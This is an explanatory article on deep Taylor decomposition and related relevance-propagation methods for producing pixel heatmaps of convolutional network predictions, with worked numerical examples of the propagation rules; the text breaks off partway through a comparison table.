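# Deep Taylor decomposition: explaining a convolutional network's prediction by positive evidence, without changing the network

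## How a convolutional network reaches a score, and what a heatmap of it shows

Deep Taylor decomposition explains single predictions of a neural network, most often one that classifies images. It divides the score that the network computed for one class, such as "cat", among the pixels of the image, so that each pixel gets a share of zero or more and the shares add up to the score. Displayed as an image, the shares form a heatmap that is brighter where pixels account for more of the score. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, which the journal *Pattern Recognition* published in 2017.

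Such methods are needed because the networks are so large. Samek, Arras and colleagues report in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, has 138 million adjustable numbers and performs about 15.5 billion elementary operations on a single picture. Nobody can find the reason for a prediction by reading through these directly, and a high success rate doesn't prove that the network's reasons are good. The same researchers describe a competition-winning model that recognised pictures of horses by a copyright tag.

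### From pixels to a score

Montavon and colleagues tried their method on pictures 28 pixels high and 56 wide, each with two handwritten digits side by side. Suppose one has a white 0 on the left and a white 7 on the right, on a black background. The picture is a grid of 1,568 numbers, with 0 for black and 1 for white. Suppose also that a small convolutional network has learned to name the one digit from 0 to 3 in such a picture, whatever higher digit is next to it.

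The basic unit of the network is the neuron, which is a short piece of arithmetic. Neuron j multiplies each of its inputs x_i by a weight w_ij, sums the products, adds a constant b_j (the bias) and passes the result through an activation function. The most common activation function in convolutional networks is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero:

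x_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j)

The output x_j is the neuron's activation, and it serves in turn as an input to the next layer.

In a convolution layer, each neuron takes its inputs from a small patch of the picture, typically 3 × 3 pixels, as Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) explain in *Convolutional neural networks*, a primer for radiologists. The neurons all use the same nine weights, called a kernel, so the layer in effect slides one small pattern detector across the picture. Suppose the kernel has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right, with a bias of zero. At the left edge of a white stroke on black, the sum is 3. At the right edge it is −3, which the ReLU turns into 0, and over plain background it is 0. The results form a grid called a feature map, which in this case shows where the left-hand edges are. The grid is 26 × 54 if the kernel has to stay inside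 the picture.

Sharing the weights greatly reduces the number of parameters. In the first layer of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest, it cuts them from more than 105 million to 34,944, according to the Stanford CS231n course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks*.

A pooling layer then shrinks the map. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 block, which leaves 13 × 27 numbers and makes the result less dependent on the exact position of a stroke. With eight kernels instead of one, the network has eight such maps, or 2,808 numbers. Deeper networks repeat convolution and pooling many times. Their later kernels run over feature maps instead of pixels, so they respond to combinations of edges, such as curves or, in photographs, wheels.

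The last layer is a dense layer, also known as a fully connected layer, in which every neuron takes all 2,808 numbers as inputs. It has four neurons, one for each class, and no ReLU. Each neuron's output is the score for its class, which can be read as the amount of evidence the network has found for that class. The softmax function usually follows and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

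Deep Taylor decomposition divides up the score for a class rather than its probability, which also depends on the scores for all the other classes. Suppose the scores for 0 and 1 are 4 and 2, and the other two are too low to matter. The softmax then gives the 0 a probability of about 88%. If the score for 1 rose to 4, that probability would fall to 50%, even though the evidence for a 0 would be unchanged. Related methods also start from the value before the softmax. For example, the procedure in *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* begins by removing any final softmax layer.

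The forward pass computes the scores from the pixels. A backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse, normally to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Each layer is simple enough that the rates at which its outputs change with its inputs are known, and combining these rates layer by layer gives the rates for all 1,568 pixels in a single pass. Training also uses a backward pass, but there the gradient measures how the network's error depends on its weights, and an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

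Deep Taylor decomposition explains a network after training, when the weights have their final values. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, call this kind of explanation post-hoc. It accounts for a trained model's predictions in terms a person can understand, such as pixels. The alternative is to build a model whose structure is readable from the start. They aim to characterise the model's behaviour, not to explain its inner workings. A heatmap that is bright along the strokes of the 0 therefore shows which parts of the image mattered, but not whether the network responded to a closed loop or to two curved edges facing each other.

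### Two questions about one score

Asking which pixels were important can mean asking which ones would change the score if they were altered. Sensitivity analysis answers this question, usually by giving each pixel the square of its gradient, (∂f/∂x_i)², where f is the score. It can also mean asking which pixels account for the score the image already has, which requires a decomposition that divides the score itself among the pixels. In the 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues use the example of a car detector, where sensitivity analysis shows what makes an image "more/less a car" and decomposition shows what makes it a car.

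The two come apart even in the simplest model there is. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, f = Σ_i w_i x_i + b. Its decomposition is there for the taking, since the score is already a sum and the share of input i is the term w_i x_i. The gradient for input i is just w_i, whatever the picture. Here is a linear detector for the digit 0, cut down to three pixels, with a bias of zero and a score of 1.5:

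| Pixel | Value x_i | Weight w_i | Share of the score, w_i x_i | Sensitivity, w_i² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the stroke of the 0 (white) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| In the hole of the 0 (black) | 0 | −3 | 0 | 9 |
| Stray white dot | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

Sensitivity analysis ranks the pixel in the hole first, and correctly so, because painting it white would cost 3 points. Yet it contributed nothing to the 1.5. The stroke did that. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), who use the linear case to make this argument in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, hold that a feature should count as relevant only if the model reacts to it and it is actually present. Squared weights capture the first condition and miss the second. (The stray dot has a negative share. Deep Taylor decomposition allows no such shares.)

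The blackness of the hole is arguably evidence for a 0, but its pixel gets a share of zero because black is coded as the number 0. Montavon and colleagues coded the pixels of their digit pictures from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white. Rewriting the same detector for that range leaves every picture's score unchanged, but it gives the pixel in the hole a share of 0.75 and adds a bias of −0.375 that belongs to no pixel. A decomposition is therefore always relative to a reference input, here the one whose values are all zero, and choosing the reference is part of choosing the explanation. There is also a choice about how to treat the bias. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, spread it evenly over the inputs in their linear example, while Samek, Arras and colleagues leave it out and accept that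 the shares add up only approximately.

The difference between the two questions is easy to see in photographs. In a 2016 paper, Samek and colleagues found that sensitivity analysis of a picture of a scooter in a street marked stretches of empty road. Those pixels are not signs of a scooter, though drawing something like a motorbike there would certainly raise the score. The decomposition marked only scooter-like structures. The researchers also disturbed the pixels that each method ranked highest, and the score fell faster when they used the decomposition's ranking. This is decent evidence that a decomposition identifies what the score is based on, but the method's developers ran the comparison, and the heatmaps they showed came from a variant that permits negative shares.

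The relevance in a decomposition can also be summed over regions of an image, which isn't meaningful for squared gradients. The same paper compares the relevance inside and outside the box around the labelled object for 20 kinds of object. Most of the relevance was inside the box for aeroplanes and sheep, while a much larger share was outside it for chairs and sofas.

### Why deep networks are harder

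In a deep network, the score is no longer a sum with one term per pixel, so we can't read each pixel's share off a formula. In some functions the inputs matter only jointly, as in f = x · y, where neither factor has a natural share of its own.

A ReLU network behaves exactly like a linear model as long as the same neurons stay above zero, so one can explain its score by multiplying each pixel by the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel, a method known as gradient × input. If the network has no biases, these products add up to the score. But the linear model changes abruptly from one picture to the next. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) ran VGG-16 on successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed far more quickly than the score itself, and a heatmap made from that gradient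 would be noisy too.

Bach and colleagues had a more basic objection to explaining a score by the gradient alone. The gradient at a picture has no direct relation to the size of the score there. They wanted to compare the picture with the closest one whose score is zero, but following the gradient leads towards a nearby peak or trough of the function, and not necessarily towards that picture.

### Where the method came from

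In July 2015, Bach and colleagues proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It assigns the whole score to the output neuron as its relevance, then works backwards. Each neuron distributes its relevance among the neurons that feed it, until all the relevance reaches the pixels. Earlier researchers had proposed something similar for other hierarchical networks. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a set of constraints rather than as a single algorithm, and any procedure that met them would qualify. The main one was that the total relevance must stay the same from layer to layer.

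The most obvious procedure treats each neuron as a little linear model. If neuron j has relevance R_j, then neuron i below it receives

R_j · x_i w_ij / Σ_i' x_i' w_i'j

where the sum runs over all of the neuron's inputs. This works well until positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Let the contributions be 4, 2 and −5.9, and let R_j be 1. The denominator is 0.1, and the three inputs receive 40, 20 and −59. Those do add up to 1, but as an explanation they are useless. Bach and colleagues therefore proposed modified rules. One adds a small constant, ε, to steady the denominator. Another handles positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by two parameters, α and β, with α − β = 1.

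The constraints did not determine the values of α and β. In 2016, Samek and colleagues favoured α = 2 and β = 1 because earlier work had obtained "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps" with them, which is a judgement by eye.

Montavon and four colleagues, who had all co-written the LRP paper, later described its choice of rules as "mainly heuristic". They set out to derive rules from a Taylor expansion, the standard way of approximating a function near a chosen point by a simpler one, and applied it to each neuron separately instead of to the whole network. The resulting rules are much like those of LRP, but the derivation sets their parameters. For layers whose inputs are never negative, it gives α = 1 and β = 0, so only positive contributions count. Deep Taylor decomposition is therefore computationally a member of the LRP family, and Montavon and colleagues mainly added a reason for preferring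 certain rules.

Software and medical papers call the method DeepTaylor. Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018) use that name in *iNNvestigate neural networks!*, which presents a toolbox for running many explanation methods on a trained network. Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020) also use it in *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis*, as does the survey *Explainable AI* (2021), which recommends the method for justifying the output of convolutional networks because it doesn't change their architecture. DeepTaylor and LRP are closely related, although Singh and colleagues list them in separate rows of their table of methods. In the sample code in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019), a comment marks a single function for dense layers as belonging to Deep Taylor, LRP and excitation backprop.

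Alber and colleagues wrote a toolbox that made these heatmaps much easier to produce. They describe what it does as "analyzing", avoiding the word "explaining", and leave the interpretation to the user.

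## What counts as positive evidence

Montavon and colleagues ruled out negative relevance before they derived any of their rules. They start from a function f that takes an image x and returns a non-negative number. Zero means the object is absent, and a positive value means it is present with a certain probability or in a certain amount. Each pixel p receives a relevance R_p(x), and three definitions specify the properties these relevances should have.

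### Three definitions

A heatmap is conservative if its relevances add up to the score:

Σ_p R_p(x) = f(x)

It is positive if none of them is below zero:

R_p(x) ≥ 0 for every pixel p

A heatmapping method is consistent if it is both conservative and positive. These conditions have to hold for every image, so they apply to the method rather than to any individual heatmap.

Together, the first two conditions guarantee an empty heatmap when the score is zero, which neither does alone. The relevances are then non-negative numbers that add up to zero, so each must be zero. A method that was only conservative could assign 3 to one pixel and −3 to another, and the heatmap would show structure where the network had detected nothing.

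This suits the network that Montavon and colleagues trained on pictures of digit pairs. They trained its single output towards 100 if the picture contained a digit from 0 to 3 and towards 0 if it didn't, so zero meant that no such digit was present. But the last layer of an ordinary classifier usually has no ReLU, so a score can be negative, and non-negative shares can't add up to a negative number. A score of zero also has no special meaning in such a network, since adding 5 to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

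By these definitions, sensitivity analysis is positive but not conservative. Gradient × input is conservative in a ReLU network without biases, but it can assign negative relevance. Montavon and colleagues use consistency as their formal test of whether a heatmapping technique is correct, and they proved that their own rules are consistent for networks with one hidden layer.

It is a weak test, as two examples of their own make clear. One method spreads the score evenly over all d pixels, whatever the picture:

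R_p(x) = f(x) / d

One method divides the score equally among the pixels, so with a score of 4 and 1,568 pixels, each pixel gets about 0.0026. Another gives the whole score to the first pixel. Both methods are consistent but worthless as explanations. Montavon and colleagues concluded that nobody can write down every property that makes a heatmap meaningful, so the choice of algorithm has to determine what the definitions don't specify.

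Samek and colleagues suggested two further criteria in 2016: the ratio of positive to negative relevance, and the relation between a pixel's relevance and its effect on the score. The even spread fails the second because it gives a stroke of the digit and an empty corner the same relevance. Montavon and colleagues checked their heatmaps by plotting the sum of the relevances against the score and counting negative values. The even spread would pass both checks, since they test only whether the relevances add up to the score and none are negative, and can't show that a heatmap reflects the decision.

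### A close call that looks uncontested

A positive heatmap assumes that the model is "devoid of contradictory evidence", as the founding paper states, so no pixel can count against the object. But trained networks have many negative weights. In the three-pixel detector of the previous section, a stray white dot lowered the score from 2 to 1.5. A positive heatmap gives the stroke 1.5 and the dot nothing. Without the dot, the stroke would have received 2, but the heatmap doesn't show that the dot caused the reduction.

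A positive map leaves out more information when the evidence against a prediction is stronger. For example, a neuron with weights of 1 and −1 and no bias gives a score of 1 for both the inputs (10, 9) and the inputs (1, 0). A fully signed map shows contributions of (10, −9) in the first case and (1, 0) in the second. A positive map assigns the whole score to the supporting input, so it shows (1, 0) both times. The positive maps alone therefore don't show that the second input nearly cancelled the first in one case and had no effect in the other.

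Deep Taylor decomposition divides the net score among the supporting inputs. This keeps the map conservative, but the opposing evidence can't be recovered from it. Computing the signed map and hiding its negative part would instead give (10, 0) in the first case, which sums to ten times the score.

There are also rules between these extremes. One is the LRP rule with α = 2 and β = 1, which Samek and colleagues valued partly because its negative scores can express contradicting evidence. Another is the γ-rule, which multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing up the relevance. According to *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024), this tilt towards positive contributions makes explanations more robust. Here is what each rule gives for the same neuron, with a third pair of inputs, (10, 1), added for comparison:

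| Rule | Inputs (10, 9), score 1 | Inputs (10, 1), score 9 | Inputs (1, 0), score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully signed | 10, −9 | 10, −1 | 1, 0 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 1.82, −0.82 | 9.47, −0.47 | 1, 0 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 2, −1 | 18, −9 | 1, 0 |
| Positive only (α = 1, β = 0) | 1, 0 | 9, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the third row, the rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives the supporting inputs 200% of a neuron's relevance and the opposing inputs −100%, however weak the opposition is. The close call and the easy win therefore get the same proportions. In the last column nothing opposes the score, so this rule falls back on the positive one. Blue patches in a map don't necessarily show how close the decision was. The γ-rule preserves some of that information, though it shrinks the negative side.

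### When a negative contribution is not an objection

Whether the 9 is evidence against the score, as assumed so far, depends on where the numbers come from. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) analyses a linear model with the same weights, 1 and −1. In the paper's data, the signal that the model should output appears only in the first input, while a distractor, which should not affect the output, adds the same amount to both inputs. The weights are right because they cancel the distractor.

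The inputs (10, 9) then consist of a signal of 1 in the first input and a distractor of 9 in both. The second input measures the distractor so that the model can subtract it, much as an edge detector with negative weights on one side subtracts the overall brightness of a photograph. Neither input is therefore evidence against the answer. The correct attribution is (1, 0), which the positive map gives. The signed map adds the distractor's 9 and −9 to these values.

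The positive rule was right in this example only by luck. Suppose instead that the signal lowers the second input and leaves the first alone. The same weights still recover the signal. The inputs (10, 9) now consist of a distractor of 10 in both places and a signal of −1 in the second, so the correct attribution is (0, 1), but the positive map attributes the output to the first input. Kindermans and colleagues stress that the weights alone aren't enough to determine which part of an input produced the output, and they propose a version of deep Taylor decomposition that learns the signal's direction from data. In VGG-16, they found that directions learned this way captured more information about a neuron's output than its weights did. This kind of cancelling is therefore probably common in real networks, and a minus sign in a heatmap is ambiguous until someone knows what the neuron was subtracting.

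### Noise, and the question of where

The usual practical argument for positive maps is that they are less noisy. In their review of medical imaging, Singh and colleagues write that DeepTaylor provides only positive evidence and can be useful for certain tasks. They add that methods providing both positive and negative evidence tend to have high-frequency noise (values that jump from one pixel to the next), which can make the results seem spurious.

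The distractors may explain this. Their contributions cancel when a neuron adds up its inputs in the forward pass, but a heatmap shows each contribution at its own pixel, where nothing cancels it. In an earlier experiment that fits this account, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016, *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*) trained a small network on handwritten digits with varying amounts of added noise. The fully signed heatmaps were crisp on clean images, partly because black pixels received no relevance, but they deteriorated as the noise increased.

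Some of the noise may come from letting relevance be negative as well as positive. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, compared several rules on VGG-16. They blurred 200 photographs patch by patch, once starting with the most relevant patches and once with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two score curves. A larger gap means the heatmap ranks the patches better. They also measured how much of the relevance, ignoring its sign, fell on the animal in 200 photographs of cats and dogs.

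| Rule | Negative share of the map | Gap between blurring curves | Relevance on the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully signed | 50% | 0.053 | 74% |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 20% | 0.431 | 86% |
| Positive only | 0% | 0.431 | 82% |
| Random map | – | −0.001 | 58% |

The fully signed map did hardly better than chance in the blurring test. Its values alternated from pixel to pixel and largely cancelled within each patch, and 92% of the score went to the biases. But the partly signed rule matched the positive rule in that test and placed slightly more relevance on the animal. Noise is therefore a good reason to reject the fully signed rule but a poor reason to reject negative relevance in general, at least for this network.

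Positive maps do well when the task is to find relevant features. *AtomEx* (2026) examines groups of visual features that count for or against a class in vision transformers, a different type of image classifier. A group that counts for the class should receive more relevance than a control. With a method that keeps only positive evidence, this was true of 87% of the groups for "beagle" and 89% for "school bus", compared with 84% and 85% with the main signed method. *IECLA* (2026) predicts how parts of an image contribute to its emotional effect. In its comparison with human annotations, non-negative heatmaps were sometimes competitive at locating the regions that mattered, although they "cannot represent opposing evidence".

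Many medical questions are of this sort. In a chest X-ray example from *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images*, a version of deep Taylor decomposition gave one of the cleanest localisations of a cloudy area in the lower lung, while some other methods also marked normal anatomy and background. This is only one image, but it shows why the method is appealing. A doctor who wants to know which spot the network reacted to may have little use for a second colour showing evidence against the prediction.

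A map with only positive scores also saves the reader from deciding how to interpret negative ones. Signed maps conventionally show positive scores in red and negative scores in blue, but *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) finds that the influence of negative scores is "not well analysed". It compares three ways of handling them: leaving them as they are, setting them to zero, and dropping the minus sign. Dropping the sign worked best for integrated gradients, a signed method that averages gradients on the way from a reference image to the actual one. This makes it harder to justify reading the method's blue pixels as counter-evidence. According to *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025), keeping only absolute values is common practice.

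### What a positive map leaves out

Deep Taylor decomposition can't explain what counted against the answer. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) raises this problem for two other methods, DeConvNet and guided backpropagation. Both discard negative gradients, which gives sharper pictures but can miss parts of the input that lower the score. The paper contrasts them with LRP, which it describes as preserving the evidence for and against a decision. Only some LRP rules do this, and the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 does not.

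The negative evidence that a positive map omits can decide the outcome. *Seeing Why* (2026) studies optical and quantum image classifiers, which are not convolutional networks. When the researchers replaced the pixels that counted most against the correct class with the picture's average colour, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 97.3% for the optical classifier and from 56.3% to 94.0% for the quantum one. They needed the correct labels to choose the pixels, so this is not a way to improve a classifier. But the result suggests that many of the errors came from pixels with evidence against the correct class, which a positive map of that class would have left blank.

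*AtomEx* suggests when opposing evidence matters. On pictures of other dog breeds, the groups that counted against "beagle" had negative relevance 85% of the time. For "school bus", it was 81% on pictures of other road vehicles. On unrelated pictures the figures were 53% and 49.5%, close to chance. Opposing evidence therefore appeared when the picture showed a similar class, which is when a user is most likely to ask why the network chose one class over the other. Signed relevance alone wasn't enough to reveal this evidence, though, since integrated gradients couldn't separate these groups from their controls on either kind of picture.

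Even reliable negative relevance would answer only part of that question. *Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers* describes negative relevance as marking features that support a class other than the assigned one. This is true when a single score separates two classes. When each class has its own score, a pixel can lower the score for "beagle" without raising the score for any other breed, and it can also raise two scores at once. Explaining why the network predicted beagle rather than basset would require decomposing the difference between their scores, with negative shares for the pixels that favour basset.

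Researchers also disagree about where counter-evidence should lie. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) introduces a metric that rewards a heatmap for placing positive relevance inside the region that experts marked and negative relevance outside it. But Nyiri and Gibaru found in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) that pixels with negative contributions helped to locate the object. If a beagle had the ears of another breed, the evidence against "beagle" would be on the dog's head, and the metric would penalise a heatmap that showed it there.

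One could also keep separate maps of the evidence for and against a prediction. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) rewrites a trained network as two streams with only non-negative weights and propagates relevance through both, which gives one set of relevances for each kind of evidence. The method then merges the two sets into a single heatmap, but a user who kept them apart would see the 10 and the 9 side by side.

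## From Taylor's theorem to rules for a single layer

Conservation and positivity restrict a heatmap but don't give a way to compute it. Montavon and colleagues compute it with Taylor's theorem, which approximates a function near a chosen point from its value and slopes there. Bazen and Joutard had already used the same expansion in econometrics to extend a method known from research on the gender pay gap to nonlinear models.

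### Expanding the whole network at once

Let x be the image and x̃ some other image of the same size. The first-order Taylor expansion of the score f at x̃ is

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p) + ε

The first term is the score of the other image. The sum has one term per pixel, which multiplies the change in that pixel by the slope of the score at x̃. The remainder ε contains whatever this straight-line approximation misses. If the other image is a root point, meaning that its score is zero, the first term disappears and each pixel's term can serve as its relevance:

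R_p = (∂f/∂x_p at x̃) · (x_p − x̃_p)

A pixel therefore receives relevance only if it differs from the same pixel in the root and the score is sensitive to that pixel at the root. For a linear model with no bias and a root at zero, the formula gives pixel i the relevance w_i x_i.

Montavon and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hypothetical building detector. The root is the same photograph with the building blurred. Subtracting it from the original leaves only the building, so the surrounding trees and sky get no relevance, however sensitive the detector is to them. A good root removes whatever made the score positive and otherwise stays as close to the original as possible.

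The explanation depends heavily on which root one picks. Take the function f = x · y from the first section, with x = 2 and y = 3, so that the score is 6. The slope with respect to x is y, and the slope with respect to y is x. Here are three of its roots:

| Root point | Relevance of x | Relevance of y | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 |

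One way to settle the matter is to take the nearest root, in this case (0, 3). In general, this means solving an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖ξ − x‖² subject to f(ξ) = 0

where ξ ranges over all permissible images. The nearest root has a useful property if f is smooth. The shortest line from the image to the set of roots meets that set at a right angle, and so does the gradient. The gradient and the difference x − x̃ then point the same way, which means that no pixel's relevance is negative.

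If a score can't fall below zero, every root is a minimum. A smooth function has zero slope at a minimum, so all the relevances would be zero. Montavon and colleagues therefore state the positivity result for a smoothed version of the ReLU that dips slightly below zero. In their experiments, they looked for the nearest point where the score was less than a tenth of its original value.

The direct approach can work for small networks. Samek and colleagues used it to explain why a two-layer network predicted low strength for a concrete sample. The sample's low cement content and below-average age contributed to the low prediction, while its high content of blast furnace slag, a by-product of iron-making, partly offset them.

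### Why this fails for large networks

The search for the nearest root is slow because each step evaluates the network and its gradient again, and every new image needs its own search. The problem is also non-convex in general, so the search may stop at a local minimum instead of the nearest root. Montavon and colleagues considered the search too computationally demanding to run on CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two large image classifiers.

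The nearest root is often a bad one, so a faster search wouldn't solve the problem. In the journal version of their paper, Montavon and colleagues point out that the nearest roots of large networks often look exactly like the original image. These roots are adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that drastically alter the network's output. An input to VGG-16 has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, so small effects add up. If the score had a slope of 0.1 in each pixel, changing every pixel by 0.001 in the right direction would lower the score by about 5. Such a root would still show the building, and subtracting it from the photograph would leave a faint pattern that nobody could interpret. A good root must remove the object and stay close to the image, and these requirements conflict in large networks, the ones that most need explaining.

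The gradient at the root is also unreliable. As the first section described, the gradient of VGG-16 jumped from one video frame to the next, and in the worst case the number of jumps grows exponentially with network depth. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, identify a more general problem behind this. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into linear regions, each a connected set of images over which the gradient stays the same. A first-order expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the root and the image lie in the same region. Deep networks can have an enormous number of tiny regions, which leaves very little room for a root.

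Outside that region, part of the score ends up in the remainder. Most of the remainder's terms involve several pixels at once, and Montavon and colleagues leave them out because they are hard to divide among the pixels. Samek and colleagues add that some neurons respond to only a few images and others to many. A prediction combines the effects of both, and there may be no single root from which a linear approximation accounts for all of them.

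ReLU networks without biases do have one root that requires no search, which is the image multiplied by a tiny number. This scaling shrinks the score almost to zero but keeps the same neurons active, so the expansion is exact. The relevances are then those of gradient × input, as Montavon and colleagues show in their 2017 tutorial. But this root is an almost blank picture instead of the same scene without the object, and the gradient is as noisy as before.

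Sensitivity analysis, at the opposite extreme, amounts to expanding the score at a point x̃ that is a tiny step δ from the image in the direction in which the score falls fastest. Each pixel's term is then δ(∂f/∂x_p)², a squared gradient times a constant. Nearly the whole score stays in the first term, f(x̃), which is not assigned to any pixel.

### One neuron at a time

Montavon and colleagues replaced the one difficult expansion with many easy ones, one per neuron. A single neuron's roots form a plane with a known equation, so finding one requires no search.

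They derived their rules on a network with one hidden layer:

x_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j)

f(x) = Σ_j x_j

Each hidden neuron j detects some pattern in the inputs, and the output adds up the detections. All biases b_j have to be zero or negative. This makes the score zero when all the inputs are zero, so the network has at least one root. (Sixt and Landgraf dispute that this is a valid root if the biases are negative, because the gradient there is zero.)

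The score first goes to the hidden neurons. A root for this step is a set of activations that add up to zero, and since ReLU activations can't be negative, all of them must be zero. The output has a slope of 1 with respect to each activation, so the expansion gives each hidden neuron a relevance equal to its activation, R_j = x_j.

The next step divides R_j among the inputs. If R_j is zero, there is nothing to divide. Otherwise, start at the input x and move in a straight line until the neuron reaches zero. Call the direction v and the distance t, so that the root is x̃_i = x_i − t v_i. The direction may be different for each neuron j. At the root, the neuron's weighted sum is zero:

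Σ_i (x_i − t v_i) w_ij + b_j = 0

Before the move, this sum was R_j. Solving for t gives

t = R_j / Σ_i v_i w_ij

Along the way the neuron is linear, with slope w_ij for input i. (Exactly at the root, the ReLU has a kink, and the derivation uses the slope on the active side.) The Taylor term for input i is therefore w_ij (x_i − x̃_i), which equals w_ij t v_i. Inserting t and adding up what input i receives from all the hidden neurons gives the general rule:

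R_i = Σ_j [v_i w_ij / Σ_i' v_i' w_i'j] R_j

This formula has no remainder, and it conserves relevance for every direction that reaches the plane, since the fractions for each neuron add up to 1. The bias doesn't appear in the formula, but a negative bias lowers R_j, which leaves less relevance to distribute among the inputs.

Positivity holds for every input if v_i never has the opposite sign to w_ij. Inputs with positive weights can then only decrease on the way to the root, and inputs with negative weights can only increase.

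The rule for a layer now depends on the direction in which the root is sought. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion*, a 2025 paper on networks that combine data from several sensors, still names the choice of root and the treatment of the bias as the two core design choices in deep Taylor decomposition.

### Four directions and the rules they give

Montavon and colleagues chose each direction v according to the values the inputs can take. They checked that the line along v stays within the permitted range and contains a root, and then inserted v into the general rule.

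If the inputs can be any real numbers, the nearest root is always available. The shortest way to a plane is at right angles to it, which here means v_i = w_ij. This gives the w²-rule:

R_i = Σ_j [w_ij² / Σ_i' w_i'j²] R_j

Because the weights are squared, no input receives negative relevance. But the input values affect the result only through R_j, so an input can receive relevance even if it is zero. Consider a neuron with inputs (1, 0), weights (1, 3) and no bias. Its score of 1 comes entirely from the first input, but the w²-rule assigns a relevance of 0.9 to the second. The corresponding root is (0.9, −0.3), which is impossible if the inputs can't be negative.

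Moving straight towards the origin means v_i = x_i, and the result is the z-rule:

R_i = Σ_j [x_i w_ij / Σ_i' x_i' w_i'j] R_j

This is the most obvious procedure from the first section, which treats each neuron as a little linear model. The line towards the origin stays within all the input ranges that Montavon and colleagues consider, and it always contains a root because the biases aren't positive. But v_i can have the opposite sign to w_ij, so the rule allows negative relevance. The relevances can also become very large, because the line can run almost parallel to the plane of roots. For the inputs (10, 9) and weights (1, −1), it reaches the plane only after 13.5 units, although the nearest root is 0.7 units away, and the relevances are 10 and −9.

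Samek and colleagues prove that using the z-rule in every layer of a ReLU network without biases gives the same result as gradient × input. Expanding each neuron separately with this rule therefore has no advantage over expanding the whole network near the origin.

The z+-rule is for inputs that are never negative, such as the activations of an earlier ReLU layer. It reduces the inputs with positive weights towards zero and leaves the others alone. In symbols, v_i is x_i if w_ij is positive and 0 otherwise. If w_ij⁺ stands for the weight when it is positive and for 0 when it isn't, the rule is

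R_i = Σ_j [x_i w_ij⁺ / Σ_i' x_i' w_i'j⁺] R_j

The line must contain a root because, at its far end, every input with a positive weight is zero, so nothing can raise the neuron's value above zero.

This rule is conservative because the fractions for each neuron j add up to 1, so the inputs together receive Σ_j R_j, which equals the score Σ_j x_j. It is also positive because the inputs, the positive parts of the weights and the relevances R_j are all nonnegative, so every R_i is too. The fractions are undefined if their denominator is zero, which happens when no input makes a positive contribution to neuron j. Since the bias isn't positive either, the neuron is then inactive and has zero relevance. With a positive bias, the neuron could be active without support from any input, and the rule couldn't redistribute its relevance.

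Pixels usually have a lowest value l_i and a highest value h_i. The zB-rule (the B stands for the box of permitted values) applies when l_i is at most zero and h_i at least zero. It moves towards the worst possible picture for the neuron, in which every pixel with a positive weight has its lowest value and every pixel with a negative weight has its highest. With w_ij⁻ for the negative part of the weight, this gives

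R_i = Σ_j [(x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / Σ_i' (x_i' w_i'j − l_i' w_i'j⁺ − h_i' w_i'j⁻)] R_j

The numerator equals (x_i − l_i) w_ij⁺ + (x_i − h_i) w_ij⁻. Neither term can be negative, because the pixel value x_i always lies between its minimum l_i and its maximum h_i.

The γ-rule from the previous section also fits this scheme. It moves towards the origin but reduces the inputs with positive weights 1 + γ times as fast. It equals the z-rule when γ is zero and approaches the z+-rule as γ grows.

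### One neuron under all four rules

Suppose a neuron has inputs (2, 1), weights (1, −1) and a bias of zero. Its score is 2 − 1 = 1, and its roots are the points where the two inputs are equal. For the zB-rule, let the inputs range from 0 to 2.

| Rule | Direction v | Root point | Distance to root | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (1, −1) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.71 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| z | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 2.24 | 2, −1 |
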